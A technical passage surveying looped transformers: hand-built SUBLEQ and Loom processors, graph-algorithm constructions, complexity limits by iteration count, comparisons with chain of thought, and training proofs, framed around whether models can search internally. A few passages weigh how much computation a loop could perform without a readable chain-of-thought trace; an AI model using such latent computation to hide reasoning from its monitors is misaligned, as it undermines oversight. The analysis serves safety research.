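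A single feedforward network can find all the bits of a sum at once, without carrying digits one at a time from right to left. Its neurons apply the function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. For whole numbers s and k, ReLU(s − k + 1) − ReLU(s − k) is 1 if s is at least k and 0 otherwise, so two neurons can test whether s has reached the threshold k. To find one bit of the sum, the network adds the values of the bits of both numbers from that place downward and tests which range the total falls in. For example, the bit worth 4 is on only for totals from 4 to 7 or from 12 to 15. In 5 + 3, the lowest three bits of the two numbers total 8, so that bit is off.

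The branch uses similar arithmetic. For each bit of the new program counter, the network computes

next = 2·ReLU(following − flag) + 2·ReLU(c − (1 − flag)) − 1.

If the flag is 0, the second term is zero and the rest gives the next address. If the flag is 1, the first term is zero and the rest gives c.

The clean-up layer works because every entry should be −1, 0 or 1. It applies a staircase function that is flat around each of these values, so an entry of 0.97 becomes exactly 1. If the errors within one iteration stay below a bound chosen in advance, itself less than 0.5, the layer removes them before the next iteration and they cannot accumulate. A tape packed into the digits of one number lacks this protection because its neighbouring values lie very close together.

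### Adding 3 and 5

Suppose cell A holds 3, cell B holds 5 and a spare cell Z holds 0. SUBLEQ can only subtract, so to add A to B, the program first subtracts 3 from Z to get −3, then subtracts −3 from 5 to get 8.

| Pass | Instruction | A | B | Z | Next instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 3 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | SUBLEQ(A, Z, 2) | 3 | 5 | −3 | 2 |
| 2 | SUBLEQ(Z, B, 3) | 3 | 8 | −3 | 3 |
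| 3 | SUBLEQ(Z, Z, 4) | 3 | 8 | 0 | 4 |

The three passes take 27 layer applications. The result is not positive in passes 1 and 3, so the program jumps to the instruction that would have come next anyway. The second pass leaves the sum in B, and the third resets Z for later use.

Instruction 4 marks the end of the program. It subtracts a cell that always holds 0 from a cell that always holds −1. The result is −1, so the program jumps back to instruction 4. Further passes repeat this instruction and change nothing.

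The program needs such an ending because the network cannot stop the loop. Giannou and colleagues run the block for T iterations, and whoever operates the network chooses T. Setting T too high only wastes time, but setting it too low stops the program before it finishes. With T = 1, for example, cell B would still contain 5. The outside code could instead check the program counter and stop the loop when it reaches the final instruction.

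### Matrix inversion and gradient descent

SUBLEQ programs for numerical work would be very long, so Giannou and colleagues also design a more flexible instruction called FLEQ. It applies a function from a fixed list to two memory cells, which may hold matrices, stores the result in a third, and then jumps to another instruction if a chosen cell is not positive. The network needs nine layers plus the number of layers used by the deepest function on the list. Matrix multiplication takes two layers and transposition takes four, so a network that includes both has 13.

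Networks of this size can run programs for matrix inversion, power iteration (which finds a matrix's dominant eigenvector by repeated multiplication) and stochastic gradient descent on a small neural network with one hidden layer. Giannou and colleagues list one attention head for each program, although in their general theorem the number of heads is the sum of the heads needed for all the functions available to a program.

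The inversion program uses Newton's method, which improves a guess X for the inverse of A by replacing it with X(2I − AX), where I is the identity matrix. For the 1 × 1 matrix 4, a first guess of 0.1 leads to 0.16, 0.218, 0.246 and 0.2499, close to the true value of 0.25. Each Newton step takes six instructions, which require six iterations of the loop, or 78 layer applications. The number of steps is also part of the input. A memory cell starts at a negative number, the program adds one to it at each step, and the program ends when the cell becomes positive.

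The gradient descent program stores the weights it trains in the memory area, while the transformer's own weights stay fixed. One version of the program moves to the next training example by increasing the addresses in its own instructions. It can do this because the instructions are part of the state, like any other data.

These programs are less exact than SUBLEQ because the clean-up layer cannot round entries that may be any real number. Functions such as the square root are approximated by sums of m smooth steps. For a general function the error shrinks as 1/√m, so an error of 0.01 requires on the order of 10,000 steps. Giannou and colleagues prove that the errors of the three programs can be made as small as desired, but only by changing λ and other constants in the weights. They report no runs of any of these networks and leave tests of the errors to future work.

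### Graph algorithms and their precision limit

A graph with n nodes can have on the order of n² edges, and a program in this format would have to store each one in the input with its own address. *Simulation of Graph Algorithms with Looped Transformers* (Back de Luca and Fountoulakis, 2024) avoids this by giving the network a separate, read-only table with one entry for every pair of nodes. Some attention heads multiply their attention weights by this table. When one of these heads attends to node 7, it retrieves row 7, which lists that node's edges. The number of parameters then doesn't depend on the graph's size.

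They construct networks for four textbook algorithms:

- Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds shortest paths: 17 layers and three heads.
- Breadth-first search, which visits nodes in order of their distance from the start: 17 layers and three heads.
- Depth-first search, which follows one path as far as it goes before backing up: 15 layers and three heads.
- Kosaraju's algorithm, which finds groups of nodes that can all reach one another: 22 layers and four heads.

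A single network with 19 layers can run any of the first three, depending on settings in the input.

Every node has its own position, so the network can update all the distances in one iteration. Finding the nearest unvisited node takes on the order of n iterations, during which flags prevent the rest of the block from overwriting anything. Dijkstra's algorithm does this search once for each node, so a full run takes on the order of n² iterations.

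Precision limits the size of the graph in three ways, although the parameter count does not. First, the network labels each node with a point on a circle, and neighboring points are a small angle δ apart, so it can label at most 2π/δ nodes. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis use δ = 0.01 in their tests, which is enough for 628 nodes.

The second limit comes from how the network selects one of two values. It subtracts a large constant Ω from the other value, so that ReLU turns it into zero. If the other value is larger than Ω, it stays positive and corrupts the result. Breadth-first and depth-first search assign priorities that grow with the number of nodes, so they can handle only about Ω nodes, and Kosaraju's algorithm only a third of that. In the tests, Ω = 100,000, so the angle is the tighter limit.

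Comparisons set the third limit. The network tests whether C is less than D by computing

(ReLU(D − C) − ReLU(D − C − ε))/ε,

which is 0 if C is at least D and 1 if D exceeds C by at least ε. A smaller gap gives a fraction, which is neither yes nor no. To keep path lengths apart, Back de Luca and Fountoulakis divide all edge weights by the smallest one. This does not always help, since weights of 1 and 1.001 still differ by only 0.001 afterwards.

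The same paper describes a constant-width SUBLEQ machine with 11 layers, whereas the vectors in Giannou and colleagues' construction grow with log n. The constant width requires higher precision, because an angle encodes the information that their construction spreads over log₂ n separate bits.

These networks run until they set a termination flag, which code outside the network checks after every iteration. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis warn that on a graph that exceeds the limits, the network may return a wrong answer or never set the flag. Rounding errors can therefore cause an algorithm that would otherwise always finish to run forever, unless the outside code also caps the number of iterations.

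Back de Luca and Fountoulakis tested the constructions on graphs from CLRS, a benchmark for algorithmic reasoning, using softmax and extra rounding layers. For each of the four algorithms, the networks were correct on all 1,032 graphs with 16 nodes and all 32 graphs with 64 nodes. The networks were not trained, so the results confirm that the hand-set weights work in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, at least on graphs about a tenth of the maximum size.

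*Simulation of Graph Algorithms with Looped Transformers* also explains why such weights would be hard to find by gradient descent. Branches and comparisons are discontinuous, and a network can only approximate them with very steep slopes, such as the 1/ε in the formula above. The correct weights therefore lie in a narrow valley of the training loss. A smaller ε makes the network execute the algorithm more exactly, but it also narrows the valley and makes the weights harder to reach. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis suspect that trained networks which generalise well may use other algorithms without conditional branching.

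### A processor without attention

*Looped ReLU MLPs May Be All You Need as Practical Programmable Computers* (Liang, Sha and colleagues, 2024) builds a SUBLEQ machine from feedforward layers alone. The machine has 23 layers, and its state is a single vector of n entries that contains the registers, the program and the data. In the version with one-bit data, each instruction takes up 3 log₂ n entries, so a state of 1,024 entries with a 20-instruction program has 382 entries left for data.

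Liang and colleagues present their machine as more efficient than a looped transformer because its computation per iteration is proportional to n log n instead of n². The comparison is not quite fair, since Giannou and colleagues point out that only the scratchpad needs to attend to the whole input, which makes the computation for their attention proportional to n. Also, n counts single numbers in one paper and whole vectors in the other.

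The construction shows that threshold tests and a loop are enough to run programs. Attention makes addressing convenient, because the same small set of weights works at every position, but it is not the source of this computing power. The universality of looped transformers is therefore weak evidence that transformers are special.

### Loom

*Loom* (Turkcan, 2026) describes a much more usable machine of the same kind and reports the results of running it. Its 22 instructions include addition, bitwise logic, conditional jumps, and reading or writing at a computed address. A compiler translates a subset of C into these instructions. The machine needs only eight layers, while the code that Giannou and colleagues released uses ten for SUBLEQ alone, according to Turkcan.

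Loom fits so many instructions into eight layers because it reduces them all to subtraction. The second layer prepares two operands according to the instruction, and the fourth subtracts one from the other using six threshold neurons per bit. To add c to b, for example, Loom computes b − (−c). To copy c it computes c − 0, and to increase b by one it computes b − (−1). Turkcan checked the subtraction on all 65,536 pairs of 8-bit numbers.

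In its default configuration, Loom has 1,024 positions, each holding 155 numbers. The scratchpad uses 32 positions, memory uses 64 and instructions use 928. Of Loom's 4.7 million parameters, 99.9% are zero. Code outside the network checks the program counter between iterations and ends the run when it reaches zero, so the program determines the number of iterations.

Turkcan reports that all 111 tests passed. Of these, 42 cover individual instructions, 19 cover interactions such as swapping two cells, and 50 are compiled C programs of up to 1,000 steps. On every program tested, the transformer gave the same results as an ordinary interpreter for the same instructions. The demonstrations include a bubble sort of eight numbers, the game Snake, a simple three-dimensional shooter and a Sudoku solver.

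Loom is very slow for a computer. One iteration takes about 10 milliseconds on a consumer graphics card. Snake needs about 84 iterations per game tick, or 0.8 seconds, and the shooter needs about 500, or five seconds. Turkcan also ran the network on a reconfigurable chip, where one iteration took 0.3 seconds, but the reported result is a single instruction that increased 5 to 6. The project page also has a playable level of the game Doom, but its compiled enemy logic runs on the interpreter, not the transformer.

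The Sudoku solver is the most relevant program for internal search because it backtracks. It tries a digit, checks it against the rules and returns to an earlier cell when it gets stuck. The number of attempts is not fixed in advance, and the run stops when the program finishes. The program has 284 instructions and uses a configuration with 160 8-bit memory cells. Turkcan does not report how many puzzles the program solved or how many iterations they took.

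The looped transformer performs this search without a written chain of thought, but its memory is limited to 1,280 bits and its instructions do not change during a run. The counting argument for loops with a fixed state therefore applies, so the machine must eventually halt or repeat itself. A larger problem would need a larger state and a recompiled program. Turkcan contrasts this with a 2026 interpreter by Christos Tzamos of Percepta, a transformer that executes programs by generating tokens and so gains memory as it runs.

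### What a construction proves

In all the SUBLEQ machines and in Loom, the weights act as a processor and a person supplies the program in the input. A processor can run a search program without being an optimizer in the sense of Hubinger and colleagues, because the program contains both the search procedure and its objective. The Sudoku solver proves that a looped transformer can carry out a search in its state, but not that training would produce one. The graph networks come closer to the case that matters for safety because their weights encode particular algorithms, such as Dijkstra's, which compares candidate routes and keeps the shortest.

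Moving a program from the input into the weights would not be hard in principle. Layers that run once before the loop could write the same instructions into padding positions for every input. But a trained network would still have to learn the instructions, the addressing scheme and the processor together, and a partial version of any one would be of little use.

Giannou and colleagues consider it conceivable that large language models use similar internal subroutines, but add that their way of designing networks "shares no similarities with how real-world language models are trained". Loom's weights also look artificial, since nearly all are zero and the rest take only 27 distinct values. Every position can also attend to every other, while a typical language model lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens.

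The constructions are still useful to anyone who wants to rule out internal search, because they show that nine layers with two heads are enough to run a general program. A shallow block or a small number of parameters therefore does not establish that a looped network is safe. An argument for safety has to rest on something else, such as the iteration budget, the memory or the training process.

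A machine that executes one instruction at a time can do little with a small iteration budget. If the block in the language model of Geiping and colleagues were the 13-layer processor, its 32 iterations would cover only the setup of the inversion program and five Newton steps. On Loom, 32 iterations would not complete one tick of Snake. But these figures apply to particular designs and are not lower bounds. A block built for one task can do far more per iteration, as the graph networks do when they update every node at once.

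Arguments from training also have an exception, because developers could insert such a processor deliberately. Giannou and colleagues suggest combining hard-coded networks with large pretrained transformers. Turkcan proposes building fixed rules, such as traffic rules, into the layers of a perception model so that it does not rely on learned approximations to execute them. In such a hybrid, the model would only have to learn by gradient descent how to write programs for the processor, not how to implement the processor itself.

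## What a given number of iterations can compute

The iteration counts of SUBLEQ programs and Loom depend on how their designers built them. Complexity theory can show how the number of iterations must grow with the input length n, whatever the weights are. Most of the results below assume that numbers have about log n bits and that the input is padded with at most n^k blank tokens for some fixed k (polynomial padding).

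### A constant number of iterations

A looped transformer that runs the same number of iterations on inputs of every length is equivalent to an ordinary transformer of fixed depth. Such networks can solve only problems in TC^0, those solvable by constant-depth circuits with threshold gates. Merrill and Sabharwal show that this holds even if the width of the vectors or the amount of padding grows polynomially with the input length n.

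In *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) prove the converse, that fixed-depth transformers with polynomial padding can solve every problem in TC^0. They rely on an older result that each such problem can be described by a logical formula about positions in the input. The formula combines tests such as "position i holds an a" with phrases such as "for some i" and "for most pairs i and j". If the formula has k variables, the network uses n^k padding tokens, one for each way of assigning positions to the variables.

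Each layer evaluates one more level of the formula at all these tokens at once. To evaluate "there is some i such that P", a token attends equally to the n tokens that differ from it only in i and averages their truth values for P. If P holds for c of them, the average is c/n, so the network only has to check whether the average exceeds 1/(2n).

TC^0 contains sorting, multiplication and division. It probably does not contain problems in which every step depends on the result of the one before, though nobody has proved this.

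### Halving and doubling with log n iterations

Suppose someone shuffles five cups with n swaps, and we want to know where each cup ends up. Following the swaps in order takes n steps. But any two moves in a row amount to a single rearrangement, so a network can repeatedly combine neighbouring moves in pairs. Eight moves become four, then two, then one, which takes three rounds, and a thousand moves take ten rounds.

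This procedure works for every regular language. Each input symbol defines a function from a machine's current state to its next state, and neighbouring functions combine just as the rearrangements do. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a looped transformer can do this with the same weights for every input length. Their network runs a block of eight layers log₂ n times, rounded up, then nine final layers.

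Much of the block computes which positions are active in the current round, which requires division with remainder. To divide 11 by 4, for example, the network first marks the multiples of 4. It marks position 8 because attention finds position 2, which is exactly a quarter of 8, but it does not mark position 11, which has no exact match. Position 11 then copies the quotient, 2, from position 8, the nearest multiple before it. Positions 8 to 11 now all store 2, and counting those after position 8 gives the remainder, 3.

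*Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues, 2024) proves that a single layer is enough for finite groups if its width can grow. A finite group is a set of reversible operations, such as the 120 rearrangements of five cups. For 1,024 moves, the paper's formulas give ten iterations of one layer with two attention heads, 54 numbers per position and 14,442 feedforward neurons. Of these neurons, 14,400 correspond to the 120 × 120 possible pairs of rearrangements. The vectors widen with log n, so no single network handles all lengths.

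Saunshi and colleagues also study p-hop induction, in which the network finds an earlier occurrence of the current letter, moves to the letter after it, and repeats this p times. One layer looped ⌊log₂ p⌋ + 2 times can solve this task, so seven iterations are enough for 32 hops.

Graph connectivity, the question of whether a path joins two vertices, yields to repeated doubling. Merrill and Sabharwal give each pair of vertices (i, j) a token that records whether a path of at most 2^t edges leads from i to j after t iterations. A path twice as long must have a vertex k near its middle, with each half within the old limit. The two layers of the loop use this fact:

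1. For every triple (i, k, j), a padding token checks whether the pairs (i, k) and (k, j) are both connected within the old limit.
2. The token for (i, j) checks whether this succeeded for any k.

The maximum path length starts at one edge and doubles with each iteration. A path never needs to visit a vertex twice, so log₂ n iterations, rounded up, are enough for a graph with n vertices. Seventeen layers before the loop determine which pair or triple each token represents, and one layer after it extracts the answer.

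### Size limits at depths 32 and 80

The same formulas give the largest input each construction can handle at a fixed depth. Merrill and Sabharwal consider 32 and 80 layers, the depths of some smaller and larger open language models.

| Construction | Layers needed | Limit at 32 layers | Limit at 80 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular languages, looped | 8⌈log₂ n⌉ + 9 | 4 symbols | 256 symbols |
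| Regular languages, different weights in each layer | 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 | 64 symbols | 262,144 symbols |
| Graph connectivity, looped | 2⌈log₂ n⌉ + 18 | 128 vertices | 2.1 billion vertices |

For the second construction, Merrill and Sabharwal give limits of 107 and 440,000 symbols. Those figures ignore the rounding up of the logarithm, and the paper's layer count supports only the lower figures in the table. A better construction may exist, so none of these numbers is an upper bound on what 32 or 80 layers can do. The ordinary transformers that Merrill and Sabharwal trained needed about 4.8 more layers for each doubling of the length, which is between what the two regular-language constructions need.

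For graph connectivity, padding becomes the limiting factor long before depth does. A graph with 128 vertices needs 2,097,152 padding tokens, and one with 2.1 billion vertices would need about 10^28. A context window of a million tokens can hold the padding for a graph of 99 vertices, which requires only seven iterations.

### Powers of the logarithm

With more iterations, the network can evaluate deeper circuits. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that for every d ≥ 1, looped transformers with polynomial padding and on the order of (log n)^d iterations solve exactly the problems in TC^d. TC^d is defined like TC^0, except that circuit depth may grow as (log n)^d. For an input of 1,024 symbols, log n is 10, its square is 100 and its cube is 1,000. The union of these classes over all d is NC.

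One direction of the proof is easy, because a constant-depth circuit can simulate one iteration and a stack of these circuits can simulate the whole run. For the other direction, Merrill and Sabharwal use a loop that evaluates any circuit described in its input. Each iteration computes every gate whose inputs are ready, so the number of iterations needed is proportional to the circuit's depth, plus about log n for preparation.

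To solve a problem in TC^d, the network must first construct the right circuit. Uniformity guarantees that a program with logarithmic memory can construct it. Such a program has only polynomially many configurations, and its run is a path through the graph of these configurations. A network that can decide connectivity can therefore reproduce the program's output.

With enough iterations to cover NC, a looped transformer can evaluate Boolean formulas, multiply a long series of matrices and recognize context-free languages (those with nested structure, like balanced brackets). But unless NC = P, which is probably false, no power of log n is enough iterations to evaluate arbitrary polynomial-size circuits or to decide whether a set of Horn clauses (which include rules such as "if A and B, then C") can be satisfied. An algorithm can cut a path in the middle and check both halves at once, but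 nobody knows a comparable shortcut for long derivations from such rules.

### What precision adds

Svete and colleagues find that precision matters mainly because it lets a network count. With logarithmic precision, padded transformers with on the order of (log n)^d iterations reach TC^d, as above. With constant precision and vectors whose width grows with log n, they reach only AC^d, whose circuits have "and", "or" and "not" gates but no threshold gates. Attention computes averages, and the average of n votes changes by only 1/n when one vote changes. In bfloat16, for example, 500 and 501 votes out of 1,000 are stored as the same value because the format has too few digits to distinguish 0.500 from 0.501.

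Increasing precision beyond about log n bits, where n is the input length, does not add expressive power, and neither does widening the vectors once precision is logarithmic. In these results, softmax attention is as powerful as hard attention if its sharpness can depend on n. Only the activations need logarithmic precision, so storing the weights at low precision does not shrink the class of problems the model can solve.

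With a constant number of iterations, low precision provably reduces what the network can compute. *The Exact Expressive Power of Fixed-Precision Looped Padded Transformers* (Svete, Merrill and Sabharwal) cites a classical proof that no AC^0 circuit family can decide whether a string contains an even number of ones, which TC^0 circuits can do. For larger d, the claim that TC^d is larger than AC^d is an unproven assumption. Any gap is at most one level, because AC^(d+1) contains all of TC^d, so a constant-precision network can make up the difference by running about log n times as many iterations.

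These constant-precision networks cannot divide or take remainders by themselves, so their positional codes have to supply the results. Svete and colleagues suggest that with simpler codes, such networks might gain less from looping.

### Polynomially many iterations, and what remains unproved

With polynomial padding and a polynomial number of iterations, looped transformers solve exactly the problems in P. The padding can serve as a Turing machine's tape, as in the universality argument for padded inputs, so they can solve every problem in P. They cannot go beyond P because an ordinary computer can simulate each iteration in polynomial time. With exponentially many iterations, they reach PSPACE, which is the most that polynomial memory allows.

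| Iterations | For n = 1,024 | Class reached with polynomial padding | A typical problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | the same as for any n | TC^0 | sorting |
| log n | 10 | TC^1 | graph connectivity |
| (log n)^d | 100 for d = 2 | TC^d, and NC over all d | evaluating circuits of depth (log n)^d |
| Polynomial | 1,048,576 for n² | P | evaluating any circuit |
| Exponential | a 309-digit number for 2^n | PSPACE | Sokoban |

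Nobody has proved that any class in this table is larger than the one just above it. The claim that a fixed-depth transformer cannot keep track of five cups depends on the conjecture that TC^0 is smaller than NC^1, a class of logarithmic-depth circuits whose gates have at most two inputs. Similar conjectures underlie the claims that directed connectivity needs more than a constant number of iterations and that raising the number of iterations to the next power of the logarithm lets a transformer compute more.

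But the classes cannot all be equal. Every problem in NC can be solved with memory that grows only as a power of log n, and by the space hierarchy theorem, polynomial memory can solve problems that this much memory cannot. Some problems in PSPACE therefore need more than (log n)^d iterations, whatever the value of d.

### What weight tying costs

Svete and colleagues show that a transformer that loops one block reaches the same class, AC^d or TC^d, as a network of the same depth with separate layers, provided that a feasible algorithm constructs those layers.

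Saunshi and colleagues prove that a single looped layer can simulate any L-layer transformer in L iterations, given one extra token. If the original has R distinct layers, the looped layer needs R times as many attention heads and about R times as many feedforward neurons. In effect, it contains all the distinct layers side by side and uses one of them at each iteration. A network with 24 distinct layers of 16 heads each would become one layer with 384 heads, repeated 24 times. This saves no parameters and multiplies the computation by about 24. Looping is more efficient when R is small, as in an algorithm that repeats a few operations.

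Xu and Sato (2025), in *On Expressive Power of Looped Transformers*, measure power differently, by how closely a loop can approximate a continuous function. The function takes N vectors of d numbers, each between 0 and 1, and returns N vectors of the same size. Reordering the inputs must reorder the outputs in the same way. Xu and Sato prove that one layer, looped enough times, can approximate any such function as closely as desired. The layer has two heads and 49d + 25 feedforward neurons, however small the allowed error.

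The proof divides the input space into cubes with sides of length δ and treats the function as constant on each cube. The number of iterations r then satisfies

r = N + 2·(1/δ)^((N+1)d + 1).

With δ = 0.1 and one number per token, this comes to 20,002 iterations for two tokens and about two trillion for ten. The number of bits per weight grows almost as fast, on the order of (1/δ)^((N+1)d), because a few parameters have to encode the outputs for all the cubes. As when a tape is stored in one number, the parameter count stays fixed only because the precision grows.

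Xu and Sato's error bound also contains two terms that they attribute to looping. One measures how much a token's output can change when only the other tokens change slightly, as the meaning of "write" differs between "I write papers" and "you write books". The other measures how much it can change when only the token itself changes. The bound is therefore worse for functions where either change can be large. Xu and Sato call this a limitation of the looped architecture, but their theorem gives only an upper bound on the error, so a better construction might avoid it.

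They address this by rescaling the block's computations by factors that depend on the iteration number. In their experiments, this improved performance beyond what adding iterations achieved, but it means the weights are no longer fully tied. As described earlier, Geiping and colleagues found that models given the iteration number could not extrapolate to more iterations, so better approximation at a fixed depth may mean less flexibility in the number of iterations.

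### Iterations compared with chain of thought

Chain of thought also gives a transformer more serial steps. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain-of-Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2025) compares it with looping by representing a computation as a graph, with one node for each operation and arrows from each result to the operations that use it. A chain of thought writes down one node at a time, so its length is proportional to the number of nodes. A loop computes all the nodes at the same depth together, so the number of iterations is proportional to the graph's depth, which is the length of its longest path. Adding 1,024 numbers in pairs takes 1,023 additions, but the graph has a depth of ten.

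The loop achieves this speed by using a larger model. In Xu and Sato's construction, every node has its own part of the state and its own share of the feedforward network, so the number of parameters grows with the size of the graph. They also allow a different model for each input length.

For short runs, loops appear to be strictly more powerful than chains of thought. As Merrill and Sabharwal note, chains with on the order of log n tokens stay in TC^0, while the same number of loop iterations is enough to decide graph connectivity. There are only polynomially many chains this short, so a constant-depth circuit can examine them all in parallel and select the one the model would have written. A loop's state has far too many possible values for this. Xu and Sato extend the comparison to every power of the logarithm. Chains with (log n)^k tokens stay in TC^(k−1), while the same number of iterations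 reaches TC^k if the vectors may be polynomially wide. This is a real advantage only if TC^(k−1) is smaller than TC^k, which is unproved.

Saunshi and colleagues prove that a looped transformer can reproduce m steps of deterministic chain of thought in m iterations. They append m blank tokens to the input, one for each token the original model would write. A counter lets each iteration fill in the next blank. Attention passes each result to the following position, and the feedforward network turns that result into the token the original model would have chosen. The blanks are essential because they provide the memory that a chain of thought gains by writing tokens. With enough blanks, looping and chain of thought are equally powerful for polynomially long runs, and both can solve every problem in P.

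Chain of thought has an advantage in Xu and Sato's comparison when the model chooses tokens at random. Some counting problems, such as counting the assignments that satisfy at least one of a list of conditions, are too hard to solve exactly, but a randomised method can come within a chosen percentage of the right answer with high probability. Their looped transformer is deterministic, so it cannot draw the samples such a method needs. This limitation seems to result from how they define the two models, since a loop could in principle receive random numbers as part of its input.

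A model can also combine the two methods by running several iterations for each token it writes. Zhou and Lu (2026), in *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers*, start from a transformer that simulates a Turing machine through a set of queues and writes one token per queue step. Their version performs L steps inside the loop before writing each token, which shortens both the text and the context window by a factor of L. With L = 3, for example, it writes the states after steps 6, 9 and 12, but not those after steps 7, 8, 10 and 11.

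The total work stays the same, and so does the total memory, because the network keeps a separate cache of past values for each iteration. Zhou and Lu assume that this cache already contains the input in the right arrangement, and they do not count the work of putting it there. They do not claim that training would produce such a network.

This method can also remove only so much text. If the machine takes t steps and uses s cells of memory, simulating it with queues takes on the order of t·s^(1/k) queue steps, where k is a fixed whole number that determines how many queues the network uses. Zhou and Lu allow L to grow only as fast as s^(1/k), so the bound on the number of written tokens never falls below the order of t, about one token per machine step. People who monitor a model by reading its chain of thought would see a sample of the computation, but the length of the text would still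 grow with the machine's running time.

### Testing every assignment

The number of iterations a computation needs can grow much faster than the memory it needs. The exhaustive search mentioned earlier, which tests every assignment of a logical formula's n yes-no variables in turn, needs only about n bits to track the current assignment but up to 2^n iterations, even if each test takes only one. For 20 variables, that is about 20 bits and up to 1,048,576 iterations, which would take almost three hours at Loom's speed of 10 milliseconds per iteration. For 30 variables, the search would take up to about four months.

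The network could also test many assignments at once, one at each token. The construction for TC^0 similarly gives each assignment of its k position variables a padding token. For an input of 1,024 symbols and k = 2, it has 1,048,576 padding tokens, which is also the number of assignments of 20 yes-no variables. Padding can thus replace iterations, but the number of tokens times the number of iterations must still be at least 2^n.

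The next table gives the largest number of variables for which a network could test every assignment. It assumes an input of 1,024 symbols and, optimistically, that each token can test one assignment per iteration.

| Iterations | One assignment at a time | 1,024 tokens in parallel | 1,048,576 tokens in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| 10 (log n for this input) | 3 | 13 | 23 |
| 100 (its square) | 6 | 16 | 26 |
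| 1,024 (the input length) | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| 1,048,576 (its square) | 20 | 30 | 40 |

With a constant number of iterations, nearly all the candidate assignments have to be tested in parallel on separate tokens. A logarithmic or polylogarithmic number of iterations lets the search cover only a few more variables. Even polynomially many iterations with polynomial padding allow only polynomially many tests, enough to search over a number of variables proportional to the logarithm of the input length. A formula of 1,024 symbols can have 100 variables, and testing every assignment would take about 2^80 iterations even with a million tokens in parallel. Exhaustive search over all the variables of a formula therefore needs exponentially many iterations.

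Zhou and Lu's construction would leave a written trace of such a search that a reader could see. A machine that tests a million assignments takes at least a million steps, so their bound on the number of written tokens is at least on the order of a million. A loop that writes nothing until it finishes would leave no such trace, but it would have to run every iteration before its first token.

A network with too few iterations to test every assignment may still be able to solve the problem by a faster method. If every condition in the formula has the form "a or b", where each may be a variable or its negation, finding paths in a graph is enough. Each condition means that if a is false, b must be true, and if b is false, a must be true. The network can represent these implications as arrows between 40 vertices, with one "true" vertex and one "false" vertex for each of the 20 variables. The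 formula is impossible to satisfy exactly when, for some variable, paths lead in both directions between its two vertices. Repeated doubling finds all the paths in six iterations, whereas exhaustive search might need 1,048,576.

For formulas with longer conditions, nobody knows whether any method always takes polynomial time. If P = NP, a polynomial number of iterations would be enough for them too. In a harder variant, two players take turns setting the variables, and the network must determine whether the first player can force the formula to be true. This problem is among the hardest in PSPACE, so a network with polynomial padding provably cannot solve it in general in a polylogarithmic number of iterations.

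## Proofs about what training finds

A few theorems show that training reaches weights that run a particular iterative algorithm, not just that such weights exist. The networks in these proofs are much simpler than real transformers. Most use linear attention, which leaves out the softmax and weights the values by plain dot products. The proofs also assume unlimited data, so training minimises the average loss over every possible example (the population loss).

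### Gradient descent inside a loop

Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues (2024), in *Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent for In-context Learning?*, study linear regression from examples in the input. Each input contains n pairs (x, y), where x is a random vector of d numbers and y = w·x. The vector w is hidden and changes from one input to the next. The network has to predict y for a new x. One way is to start from the guess w = 0 and improve it by gradient descent:

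w ← w + (1/n)·A·Σ(y − w·x)x.

The matrix A, called a preconditioner, sets the step size in each direction.

A single layer of linear attention can perform this step, so L iterations perform L steps. Each example's position stores the remaining error, y − w·x, and the network never stores w itself. Attention updates all the errors together. Suppose each x is a single number, A = 1 and the squares of the x's average 1.1. Each iteration then multiplies the error in w by 1 − 1.1 = −0.1, so three iterations shrink it to a thousandth of its original size.

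Gatmiry and colleagues prove that the loss is lowest when A is close to the inverse of the inputs' covariance matrix, which describes how widely the inputs spread in each direction. For inputs that spread equally in all directions, they also prove that training gets close to this minimum. The loss is not convex, so training could stall at a poor solution, but they rule this out by showing that the gradient cannot be small while the loss is well above its minimum.

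However, this setting leaves little for training to determine. Gatmiry and colleagues fix most of the attention weights and train only A and a vector u, and their convergence proof covers only u = 0. With u = 0, the network runs L steps of gradient descent for any A, so training only adjusts the step sizes.

The theorem about the best A also needs at least 64·L²·d⁴·16^L examples per input. For two iterations and two-dimensional data, this is 1,048,576 examples, and the theorem then guarantees only that the loss is at most 1. This bound does not show that looping helps, because a single step of gradient descent achieves a far lower loss. Huang, Wang and Lee (2025), in *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought*, derive the best step size for one step, n/(n + d + 1), which gives a loss of about 0.000006 in this case.

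Huang and colleagues use a different analysis to prove that looping does improve on a single layer for this problem. Their main theorem concerns a transformer that learns to write out successive estimates of w as a chain of thought. The transformer's training data contain the correct estimate after each step of gradient descent, so the algorithm comes from the data. *Bypassing the Exponential Dependency* (2024) shows that a linear looped transformer can run gradient descent without exponentially many examples, as long as the examples are well-conditioned, which roughly means that they cover every direction adequately.

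### The power method

In *Looped Transformers with Layer Normalization Provably Learn the Power Method*, Wu, Zhang and Cao (2026) let training change every entry of the attention matrices. Their network receives n unit vectors, the columns of a matrix X, and has to find their principal component, the direction with which they line up best. The power method finds this direction by starting from a random vector a, then repeatedly multiplying it by M = XXᵀ and rescaling the result to length one.

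The training loss depends only on how far the output after L iterations is from the correct direction, so nothing in it refers to the power method. The weights start at zero, except for one block of the value matrix, which starts as the identity. The data have no preferred direction, and Wu and colleagues prove that this symmetry keeps almost all the weights at zero throughout training. Only two numbers change. If ρ is their product, each iteration replaces a with

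a + ρMa, rescaled to length one.

During training, ρ grows in proportion to the square root of the number of steps. Eventually ρMa is so much larger than a that the block performs an ordinary power iteration. Suppose the two largest eigenvalues of M are 4 and 2. Each iteration then shrinks the second component, relative to the principal one, by a factor of (1 + 2ρ)/(1 + 4ρ). The factor is 0.6 for ρ = 1 and 0.512 for ρ = 10, and it approaches 0.5, the rate of the power method, as ρ grows.

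The rescaling step, a form of layer normalization, is essential. The residual connection adds the old vector a back in at every iteration, and the network can make a's contribution negligible only with a very large ρ. Without rescaling, a very large ρ would produce a vector of the wrong length. Wu and colleagues prove that training without rescaling settles on a finite ρ, even if the target is the exact result of one power iteration.

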